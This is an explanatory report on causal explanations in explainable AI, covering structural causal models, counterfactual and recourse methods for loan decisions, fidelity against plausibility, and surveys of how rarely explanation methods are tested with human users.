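# Causal explanations of AI decisions and whether people understand them

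## What counts as a causal explanation of an AI decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods for explaining to people why an AI system gave a particular output. Many of these methods present features of the input, earlier events, or parts of the system as causes of the output. Researchers mostly judge such methods by how well the explanations match the system. They less often study the separate questions of whether people understand the explanations and whether they would have explained the decisions the same way themselves.

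Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. The applicant asks why, and the bank could truthfully give any of these answers:

- Low income took 30 points off the applicant's score, existing debts took off 12, and a long tenancy added 5.
- With an income above $15,000, the applicant would have got the loan.
- The bank turns down risky applicants in order to limit its losses from unpaid loans.

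The list of points is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to the output. The sentence about income is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) uses this sentence as an example. The remark about losses is a teleological explanation, which cites a goal or purpose. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts teleological explanation with mechanistic explanation, which cites preceding events or conditions, as in "the car stopped because it ran out of gas".

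The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on a similar refusal. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month, according to cdbf.ch's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand and challenge the decision. An exact list of weights could easily fail to meet that requirement.

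### Causes and interventions

Many philosophers hold that to explain an event is to convey what it depended on. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) illustrates this with a walk in the park. Telling someone about the walk is ordinarily a description, but it becomes an explanation when the listener wants to know why the speaker's shoes are muddy.

Dependence of this kind is stronger than regular association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose needle moves when air pressure falls. Falling pressure also brings storms, so the needle's movement is associated with storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one. The manipulability theory of causation builds on this observation by defining a cause as something that changes the effect when manipulated in the right way.

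A structural causal model makes the idea precise. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation that sets each variable from its causes and a noise term. For the barometer, let *Z* be air pressure, *X* the reading and *Y* the storm:

*Z* = *U*<sub>Z</sub>
*X* = *f*(*Z*, *U*<sub>X</sub>)
*Y* = *g*(*Z*, *U*<sub>Y</sub>)

The *U* terms stand for everything the model leaves out. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for *X* with the value *x* and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this deletes the arrows that point into *X*.

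Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days, the barometer is right 90% of the time, and a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others. Someone who sees the barometer read "low" should expect a storm with a probability of about 57%. Someone who forces the needle to "low" should expect one with a probability of 20%, the same as on any day, because the needle's position no longer depends on the pressure. The reading is therefore not a cause of storms in this model. Pressure is a cause, because forcing it low would raise the probability of a storm to 80% and forcing it high would lower it to 5%.

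The manipulation must be what philosophers call surgical, meaning that it can change the effect only through the variable under study. If an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, they may recover because being treated cheers them up. Recovery then varies with the experimenter's choice to give the drug, even though the drug itself doesn't cause it.

Structural causal models can also be used to work out what would have happened in a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the equations give a high flame and well-done meat. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, one replaces the equation for the flame with the value "low" and solves the other equations again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still high, because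 the change affects only what the flame causes, not what causes the flame.

XAI researchers use the word "counterfactual" more loosely. In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, a review of 51 publications, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) point out that a counterfactual explanation in XAI usually means the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction. This report calls such a change a minimal edit. Finding one requires only a copy of the software and a way to search through possible inputs, not a causal model of the applicant's life.

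### The model's output and the outcome in the world

A causal question about the loan can therefore be about what made the software refuse it or about what makes borrowers default. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) separates these questions by giving each feature two variables, its true value in the world and the value entered into the algorithm. The applicant's salary and the number in the salary field normally agree, but one can change the number without changing the salary. The inputs are causes of the output in the full interventionist sense, however the real features are causally related.

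It is much easier to learn what causes the software's decision than what causes borrowers to default. Anyone with access to the software can change an input and run it again. To learn what causes default, a researcher needs either an experiment on borrowers or assumptions about the data that are difficult to check.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tests two versions of SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, on a model of loan default. The observational version respects the correlations among features, so a feature can get credit merely for being correlated with another. The interventional version breaks those correlations and credits only features that the model uses. The experimenters replaced up to ten features with their average values, following each version's order of importance. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional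 ranking. This is good evidence about which features drive the model's predictions, but it is no evidence that changing those features would have made any applicant more likely to repay.

For the question about the world, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the effect of a feature *X<sub>i</sub>* on an outcome *Y* as

Δ<sub>i</sub> = E[*Y* | do(*X<sub>i</sub>* = +1)] − E[*Y* | do(*X<sub>i</sub>* = −1)],

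which is the average change in the outcome when one moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They compared this quantity with SHAP importance on five small causal graphs. For a direct cause of the outcome both were high. For a feature that the outcome itself causes, SHAP importance was high and the true effect was zero. Calls from a debt collector would be such a feature: they are an excellent sign of default, and disconnecting the phone repays nothing. The reverse also occurred. In a chain where *X*<sub>1</sub> affects *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> affects the outcome, the predictive model got all it needed from *X*<sub>2</sub>, so *X*<sub>1</sub> looked unimportant even though changing it would have had a large effect.

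Flaxman and colleagues trained a network on simulated data to estimate these effects from an ordinary table. On new simulations with linear relationships, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the linear simulations included hidden common causes, which we should expect in real lending data.

Confusing the two questions does practical harm when an explanation is also used as advice. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that adding Python and AI to a résumé would have turned a rejection into an interview. This may be true of the screening software, but it doesn't show whether the new skills would make the applicant better at the job. Shmueli and colleagues warn that such explanations can recommend changes that have no causal effect in reality.

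Chou and colleagues surveyed the counterfactual algorithms that work on any model and concluded that they have no grounding in a causal theory and produce spurious correlations. This seems right about causes in the world but too harsh about causes of the software's output. An algorithm that changes an input and reruns the model has intervened on it, and if the decision flips, the algorithm has found a cause of the output.

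### Fidelity, plausibility and understanding

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the system's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers to treat it as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the system must lose something. In a common test called erasure, the tester deletes the words or pixels that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires, at minimum, that an explanation be able to fail any such check. If a method produces the same explanation after someone randomly scrambles the model's weights, the explanation cannot have been about that model.

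Plausibility is how natural or convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it has fidelity. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually measure it by comparing the words a method highlights with the words people highlight, or by asking people.

In this report, understanding means what a person can do after receiving an explanation, not how satisfied they feel with it. The standard test is forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output for a case without being shown that output.

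An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others. A printout of every multiplication inside the bank's neural network would have perfect fidelity, but no applicant would find it natural or be able to predict anything from it. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, also write that people can take in text, images and graphics of up to three dimensions, but not the long vectors with which neural networks represent words.

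As an example of an explanation that is only plausible, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second program, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each of the model's decisions. These justifications will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this perhaps the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending may mistake the text for the model's real reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same worry about self-explanations, in which language models explain their own answers in words, and attributes the imbalance between plausibility and faithfulness to how developers train the models.

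People can also understand an explanation that is not faithful to the system. Suppose the bank's poorest branch uses blue forms, and someone tells applicants that the software refuses blue forms. The software never receives the colour, but people who follow this rule would still predict most refusals correctly until the branch changed the colour of its forms. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system's help, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and a good fidelity score is equally weak evidence that anyone can use it.

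### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they have to do.

Functionally grounded evaluation, the cheapest level, involves no human participants. A researcher computes a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as a fidelity score or the number of features it mentions, where fewer is better. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, attempt forward simulation, or say how an input would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). In application-grounded evaluation, the real users do the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers should compare the explanations with ones written by human colleagues.

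Doshi-Velez and Kim accept computed measures as proxies once experiments with people have validated them. Shorter decision trees, for example, count as better explanations only if somebody has shown that people follow short trees more easily.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on everyday explanation by psychologists and philosophers, work that XAI researchers had paid little attention to. He found that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event. Miller's example is a program that labels a picture "spider". The eight legs explain the label to someone who expected "beetle", since beetles have six, but not to someone who expected "octopus", since an octopus also has eight.

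People also select one or two causes from a very long history, with predictable biases, and rarely want the whole history. Their explanations are social too, because they fit them to what they believe the listener already knows. Miller adds that citing probabilities works less well than citing causes, even when the probabilities are correct. He also describes an eye-tracking experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, in which people judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate. Their eyes traced the path the second ball would have taken without the collision, so people seem to consider counterfactuals when they judge causes.

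By these standards, a list of forty feature weights is a poor answer to the refused applicant, and the sentence about $15,000 is a fairly good one. However, most of this evidence comes from people explaining human behaviour and everyday events to each other. Miller's case for applying it to software relies on an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people treat artificial agents as somewhat human and so expect the same sort of explanation. This hypothesis about users may hold for a self-driving car but not for a credit score.

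Holzinger and colleagues coined the term "causability" for the extent to which an explanation gives a person a specified level of causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a particular context of use. They treat explainability as a property of the system and causability as a property of the person. To measure causability, *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposed the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. In the published illustration, one doctor rated a standard calculator of heart-disease risk, which scored 0.86. The questionnaire records what people think they have understood rather than what they actually understand, so a persuasive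 but false explanation could score well.

Gyevnar and colleagues object to how the field applied Miller's advice. His review encouraged much work on algorithms for causal explanation, but they argue that most of this work never justified its notion of cause by reference to people. Researchers seldom ran user evaluations and relied on fidelity, a metric that Gyevnar and colleagues call "ill-suited to assess whether people would give these explanations on their own". Gyevnar and colleagues then collected people's own explanations of driving decisions.

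Their complaint is correct but incomplete. A fidelity score compares an explanation with a machine and involves no people. Jacovi and Goldberg would agree, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that human judgement should stay out of fidelity tests, because people who could tell whether an explanation was accurate would not need it. Researchers can accommodate both positions by running fidelity tests without people and separate tests with them. The harder problem is that the explanation people would give on their own may be false of the system. An algorithm that imitates it would then produce explanations that are more plausible but less faithful.

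How serious that conflict is depends on the algorithm, and the main families look for rather different things. One family searches for actual causes, drawing on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of what caused a particular event. The definition requires a cause to be minimal. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), two children throw stones at a bottle and it shatters. "Both of them threw" does not qualify as an explanation, because it includes more than was needed to shatter the bottle.

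| Family | What the algorithm does | What a person receives | Whose causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | Searches for a minimal edit to the input | "With an income above $15,000, you would have got the loan" | The model's output |
| Recourse on a causal graph | Searches for actions, and works out their effects on the person's other features before rerunning the model | Advice on what to do to get a different decision | The model's output, by way of causes in the world |
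| Causal attribution | Divides an output among the features, using interventions or a causal graph | A score for each feature | The model's output or the outcome in the world, depending on the method |
| Actual causes | Searches for a minimal set of facts that made the difference in this case | A short list of facts, or a patch of an image | Usually the model's output |
| Simulation of agents | Reruns a situation under changed conditions and compares what the agent does | "It slowed down because the other car was about to turn" | The agent's behaviour |
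| Intervention on a network's internal parts | Overwrites or switches off components and records the change in output | A diagram of the components involved | The model's output |

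## How often explanation methods are tested on people

Researchers seldom test explanation methods on people. Published estimates of the share of papers that do range from under 1% to about a third. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate from a large sample in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a librarian designing a search of Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints.

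### The 0.7% figure

Suh and colleagues first collected English-language papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". After leaving out reviews and workshop papers, they had 18,254 papers. They then kept only the 253 whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

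Three people then scored each of the 253 papers, giving a 1 if its authors had run any experiment to test the method on people and a 0 if they had not. The scorers set aside 16 papers as off topic, including philosophical arguments about explainability. Of the remaining 237, 128 included such an experiment and 109 did not. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that she had expected 30% or 40%.

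The 109 papers that failed did not test explanations on people, although their abstracts used the vocabulary of human testing. Some treated the method as explainable by design and therefore not needing an experiment. Others compared the method's output with labels that people had supplied, but never showed anyone an explanation.

The 0.7% is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. The calculation assumes that none of the 18,001 papers the team didn't read contains a user study. But authors often leave small experiments out of the abstract, and the search terms did not include "user study", the usual name for such an experiment. A paper whose abstract mentions a user study could therefore be counted as having none. Suh and colleagues also write that among every 1,000 papers that don't explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide evidence from people. They have no basis for this claim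 because they didn't read those papers.

The denominator is also a problem because it may well include papers that propose no new explanation method, such as one by a hospital team that runs an existing attribution method on its own data and mentions "explainable AI" in the abstract. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a refined search could separate different types of explainable AI research. They also point out that if their search had missed nine out of every ten papers that tested explanations on people, the true share would still be only 7%. That figure seems safer to quote than 0.7%.

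Other searches found more papers with user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 XAI papers with user studies up to July 2022; the number rose from 6 in 2018 to 84 in 2021. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) covers 97, found with search terms that included "user study" and "participant". The largest collection is in *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 607 XAI papers that contain a user study and argues that XAI cannot advance without better ones.

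Pičulin and colleagues collected only papers with user studies, so their collection alone can't be used to work out how often methods are tested. Suh and colleagues started from the whole field and looked for the tested papers within it. Dividing the 607 papers in the first collection by the 18,254 in the second gives 3.3%, but this is only a rough guide because the two collections may not overlap. Still, the 128 tested papers that Suh and colleagues found seem very unlikely to be close to a full count.

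### Counts within narrower fields

Researchers who examine a smaller set of papers usually report higher rates. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, for *Position*, an ICML paper on the foundations of explainability. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test fidelity, but only 11% claimed to include a user study.

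This approach doesn't depend on the exact wording of an abstract, but Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand, and agreed with 88% of them. With 20 different questions, that is roughly one check per question, so the 11% could be quite inaccurate. The result was stable, though, at 9% to 11% in each of the six conference meetings they covered. In smaller samples from CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), the share was 19% to 20%. They did not count papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

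Suh and colleagues quote three earlier reviews. Miller and two co-authors looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, none of which included empirical testing. Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated a method with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few attractive examples. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) covers 25 papers on systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, 17 of which had no user testing.

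Only one of these counts is specific to counterfactual explanations, a 2021 survey of 117 papers by a group at University College Dublin. Of those papers, 100 each proposed a distinct method. User studies of some kind appeared in 36 of the 117 papers (31%). Researchers tested their own proposed method on users in 25 papers, and compared it with a rival method in user tests in just 7. The survey's abstract gives the share of user-tested methods as 21%, which seems to be 25 divided by all 117 papers. As a share of the 100 methods, it would be 25%.

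Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, repeat these figures rather than making a new count, although they give the total as 127 papers. This looks like a slip, since 36 is 31% of 117. They also quote the 7% figure twice, once for methods whose specific claims have been tested on users and once for comparisons between algorithms.

| Count | Papers examined | Share with a test on people |
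|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers that mention XAI | 0.7% (a floor) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 papers from leading AI conferences | About 20% |
| Dublin survey | 117 papers on counterfactual explanations | 31% for any user study |
| Dublin survey | 100 counterfactual methods | 25% for a test of the method itself, 7% for a comparison with another method |
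| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Miller and co-authors | 23 papers from a 2017 workshop | None |

Most of the spread comes from which papers each team counted and how closely it examined them. The rest comes from what counts as a test. The Dublin figures are the most useful here because they cover one literature under three standards. The gap between 36 and 25 exists because a study can show that handwritten counterfactual explanations help people without ever running an algorithm. Such a study supports counterfactuals as a format, but it is weak evidence for any particular algorithm, whose counterfactuals may look quite different from the handwritten ones.

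None of these counts gives a separate rate of user testing for the other families of causal explanation, such as searches for actual causes or interventions on a network's internal parts. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 19% of the papers in their sample as work on internal mechanisms and 18% as feature attribution, but they did not report user studies by topic.

### What the surveys of algorithms check

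Since so few methods have been tested on users, their designers must be judging them in other ways. For counterfactual methods, they usually use a computed property, such as the distance between the original input and the changed one, or the number of features that differ. The Dublin group objected that nobody had shown which distance measure, if any, matches what people find plausible. An algorithm that minimises distance might explain the price of a two-room house by comparing it with a house of 2.312 rooms, which is very close to the original but makes no sense to a buyer.

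Surveys of the algorithms have mostly compared them with theory. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* (Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, 2021) examined how far the computational frameworks draw on theoretical accounts of explanation and reported several shortcomings. Chou and colleagues sorted algorithms by the theory behind them and reviewed the properties and distance functions that researchers use to define a good counterfactual.

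Chou and colleagues then inferred from the missing causal theory that the algorithms "cannot promote causability to a human decision-maker". But causability depends on what a person comes to understand, so it has to be tested on people, not inferred from a review of the mathematics. An algorithm might help people see what drives a decision even if it has no causal theory behind it, and people might be confused by a flawless causal graph.

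### The quality of the user studies

Testing explanations on people more often would help only if the tests were informative, and many are not. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they examined lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most of the studies also used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to the real ones.

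A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the decision. For example, the bank could tell the refused applicant that "the software assessed your application and it did not meet the criteria". *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is a flawed design, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than none. It cites early research in which placebo explanations satisfied users about as well as informative ones. Higher satisfaction ratings for a method than for no explanation may therefore show only that people like to be given a reason. Tests of understanding should suffer less from this problem, since a placebo explanation doesn't help people predict the system's next output.

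The choice of comparison also matters when researchers want to recommend one type of explanation over another. Delaney and colleagues describe an early experiment by Lim and colleagues in which four types of explanation all improved people's performance compared with no explanation, but the counterfactual type did no better than the other three. If the experiment had compared counterfactual explanations only with no explanation, the result would have looked like a success for counterfactuals.

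Suh and colleagues counted any human evaluation, however limited, and found much of it weak. In many of the 128 papers, researchers asked people little more than whether the explanation was explainable, yes or no. In others, they asked which of two explanations was better when one was plainly worse, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. The answers to these questions don't show whether anyone understood the system.

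The samples were often poor as well:

- Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number.
- Many did not disclose the participants' expertise, education or relationship to the authors. A colleague from the same laboratory has an obvious motive to be kind.
- Many used college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts.
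- Some that did recruit experts had only two or three.

The smallest study in Wells and Bednarz's review had 3 experts, and the largest had 191 people recruited online. Three experts can reveal a glaring fault, but their approval is weak evidence for a method, because even if half of all experts would reject it, three picked at random would all approve it one time in eight. Some of the papers did not describe where participants came from or whether they knew any machine learning. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of 100 user studies, reports similar gaps, along with unclear procedures and unspecified measures.

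Delaney and colleagues also criticize most counterfactual studies for being "system-centered", meaning that people only react to explanations a machine gives them. Researchers can learn from such studies which of the available explanations people prefer, but not whether people would have explained the decision differently.

### Methods meant for engineers and scientists

One reply to these counts is that many explanation methods were never meant for the public. An engineer may use one to find a bug, or a scientist may use one to learn how a network does arithmetic, and neither needs a lay person's approval.

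Moshkovitz and colleagues largely accept this for science. They criticize methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders, and exempt research on a model's internals whose main goal is to understand deep learning. Suh and colleagues similarly exempt papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, since experts in the subject can check the discovered principle directly. They suppose such papers are a small minority of the field, though they did not count them.

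The exemption seems right, but it covers less than it might appear to, because engineers are users too. If a method is said to help engineers find bugs, the natural test is to give it to some engineers and see whether they find more bugs. That is a user study with engineers as the participants.

There is some evidence that engineers and researchers could use help with explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods on a recent project. Half had intended the explanations for experts outside machine learning, and 29% for non-experts. Of those surveyed, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 44% had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Only 12% had run a user study. Even so, 76% said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues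 are cautious about this figure because people who liked the methods may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The most common way to check correctness, used by 44% of the respondents, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility more than fidelity. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray. A radiologist would probably reject a faithful explanation, which would highlight the stamp, and accept an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs.

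Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that XAI can develop its methods first and its theoretical foundations later, as deep learning did. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, better predictions, and that XAI has none. This is persuasive when the goal is to benefit users, because a rising fidelity score doesn't show that explanations are helping them more.

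They don't want a user study for every new method because of the expense. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they would first validate automated scores against experiments with people, in their case on a specific task, and then use the scores as a cheaper complement to further experiments. They say fidelity would usually still be necessary but isn't enough. For example, a heat map may correctly highlight a lesion on a mammogram that the radiologist had already spotted, without providing any information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

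## Counterfactual explanations of a refused loan

Someone refused a loan may care less about how the bank's software works than about what to do next. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people in this position understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result, without needing to know the software's internal logic.

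The idea caught on quickly. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos report in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* that there are more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations.

### Searching for a minimal edit

When developers train a model, a computer adjusts the model's weights *w* until the predictions fit the training data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Starting from the applicant's data *x*, they look for altered data *x′* that solve

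min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(*f<sub>w</sub>*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

where *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x′*) is the model's prediction for the altered data and *y′* is the prediction the applicant wants. The squared term is zero when the prediction reaches the target and grows as it moves away. The distance *d* penalises changes to the applicant's real data. The number λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance. If λ is small, the best solution is to change almost nothing and leave the loan refused, so the computer solves the problem repeatedly and raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

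Many counterfactuals can reach the target. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, which is $25,000 short. Raising the salary to $100,000 would be enough, as would raising savings to $30,000 or raising both by less, for example to a salary of $87,500 and savings of $27,500. The squared term is zero for all of these, so the choice among them depends entirely on the distance measure.

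With ordinary straight-line distance in dollars, the closest solution changes both features, to a salary of about $75,960 and savings of about $29,810. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that usually changes fewer features:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |*x<sub>k</sub>* − *x′<sub>k</sub>*| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which measures how much the feature typically varies between people. Suppose it is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for savings. Raising savings by $5,000 is then a change of 0.5 MADs and raising salary by $25,000 is a change of 1.25, so the bank would tell the applicant about savings. If the MAD for savings were only $2,000, the same savings increase would be a change of 2.5 MADs, and the bank would tell the applicant about salary instead. Both explanations are true of the software, and the choice between them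 depends on other people's finances.

With a neural network, the search can also get stuck at different solutions depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points, keep the best result, and suggest offering the others as alternatives.

The researchers tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. Models trained on these data tend to be biased against Black students. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. Plain squared distance gave impossible answers, including fractional values for race and a grade average of −1.6. With the weighted distance, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the answers made more sense. All five students would have needed a different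 exam score, and the two Black students would also have needed to be white.

A counterfactual that changes the applicant's race is useless as advice, but it explains the decision faithfully, and it matters because it shows that the model uses race. Wachter and colleagues warn that one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

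Later researchers mostly kept this kind of search and added constraints. Some researchers limit how many features may change, assuming that people find short explanations easier to follow. Others look for several different explanations, so that an applicant who can't earn more might learn that saving more would also work. Berk Ustun and colleagues introduced actionability constraints, which limit the explanation to features the person can change. These constraints would rule out a lower age, for example.

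Another common constraint keeps the altered data close to the data of real people. Without it, the search may find a change that would reverse the decision but doesn't match any real applicant. In image recognition, essentially the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people can barely see the difference, but the model labels them differently.

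The actionability constraint improves the advice in an explanation, but it can make the explanation a worse account of the decision. If Wachter and colleagues had not allowed race to change, the two Black students' explanations would not have mentioned race and would have lost the evidence of bias.

### From an edit to an action

Karimi and colleagues object that a counterfactual explanation tells people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". The search for a counterfactual assumes that a person can change one feature while everything else stays the same, although people who earn more usually save more too. Taken literally, the advice to raise one's salary from $75,000 to $100,000 would mean saving none of the extra $25,000.

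They propose to treat recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision, as a choice among interventions in a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances. In their example, home-seekers save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a noise term. The effect of a $10,000 raise on our applicant then takes three steps to work out:

1. Infer the noise terms. The 30% rule predicts savings of $22,500 on a salary of $75,000. The applicant has $25,000, so the noise term is $2,500, and savings = 0.3 × salary + 2,500.
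2. Intervene by setting the salary to $85,000.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Savings rise to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

The applicant needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000 for the bank to approve the loan, because each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents of savings. The bank gives 1 point for each dollar of salary and 5 points for each dollar of savings, so each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points in total.

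The general problem is to find the set of actions *A* that solves

min<sub>A</sub> cost(*A*; *x*) subject to *h*(*x<sub>A</sub>*) ≠ *h*(*x*),

where *h* is the bank's decision and *x<sub>A</sub>* is the applicant's data after the three steps. The quantity to minimise is now the cost of acting rather than the distance between two sets of data. Karimi and colleagues measure cost by dividing each change by the feature's range, and on this measure the $10,000 raise costs about half as much as adding $5,000 to savings. An applicant with generous parents would probably disagree.

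Following the advice can also have side effects that cancel its benefit. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, farmers want a model to predict a better rice harvest, and a counterfactual explanation recommends a paddy at a higher altitude. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, and the colder air may leave the prediction unchanged.

The same thing could happen with a loan. Suppose the bank also gave 15,000 points for each year in the applicant's current job and set the threshold at 270,000. An applicant with three years in the job would again be 25,000 points short, and a salary of $100,000 would again be a minimal edit. If the applicant got that salary by changing employers, savings would rise to $32,500, but the years in the job would fall to zero. The new score would be 262,500, so the bank would refuse the loan again.

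Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, advice taken directly from a minimal edit is guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes have no effect on other features. In the original loan example, salary affects other features but savings do not.

The causal approach also distinguishes features that can change from features the applicant can change directly. An applicant's race cannot change, and their credit score changes only as a result of other changes, such as higher savings, but they can act on their bank balance directly. The model should also reflect how the applicant makes the change. Someone who borrows $5,000 from family adds to their savings but still saves from their salary, so the link from salary to savings should stay in the model.

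Karimi and colleagues tried their method on a well-known set of German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the minimal edit was to wait six years, until he was 38. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 people the model had rated as risky, following the minimal edits took an average of 39% more effort than following the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

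The causal method was bound to win this comparison because it looks for the action that takes the least effort among those that work according to the causal model. The percentages show how much less effort that action takes only if the fitted causal equations are right and the effort formula matches what people find difficult, and the experiment checked neither assumption.

### When nobody knows the equations

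The loan example works because we know that this applicant's savings equal 0.3 × salary + 2,500. A real bank would have to estimate such an equation from data. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, nobody who lacks the true equations can in general guarantee that the action will work, however much data they have.

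Their proof uses two models that fit the same data but disagree about an individual. In a simplified version, everyone has a hidden number between 0 and 10, with every number equally likely. An action sets some feature to the person's hidden number in one model, and to 10 minus that number in the other. Both models predict the same spread of results across a population, so even a randomised experiment can't show which is right. But for someone whose hidden number is 0, one model predicts a result of 0 and the other predicts 10. Finding out which is right would require observing the same person both with and without the action, all else being equal.

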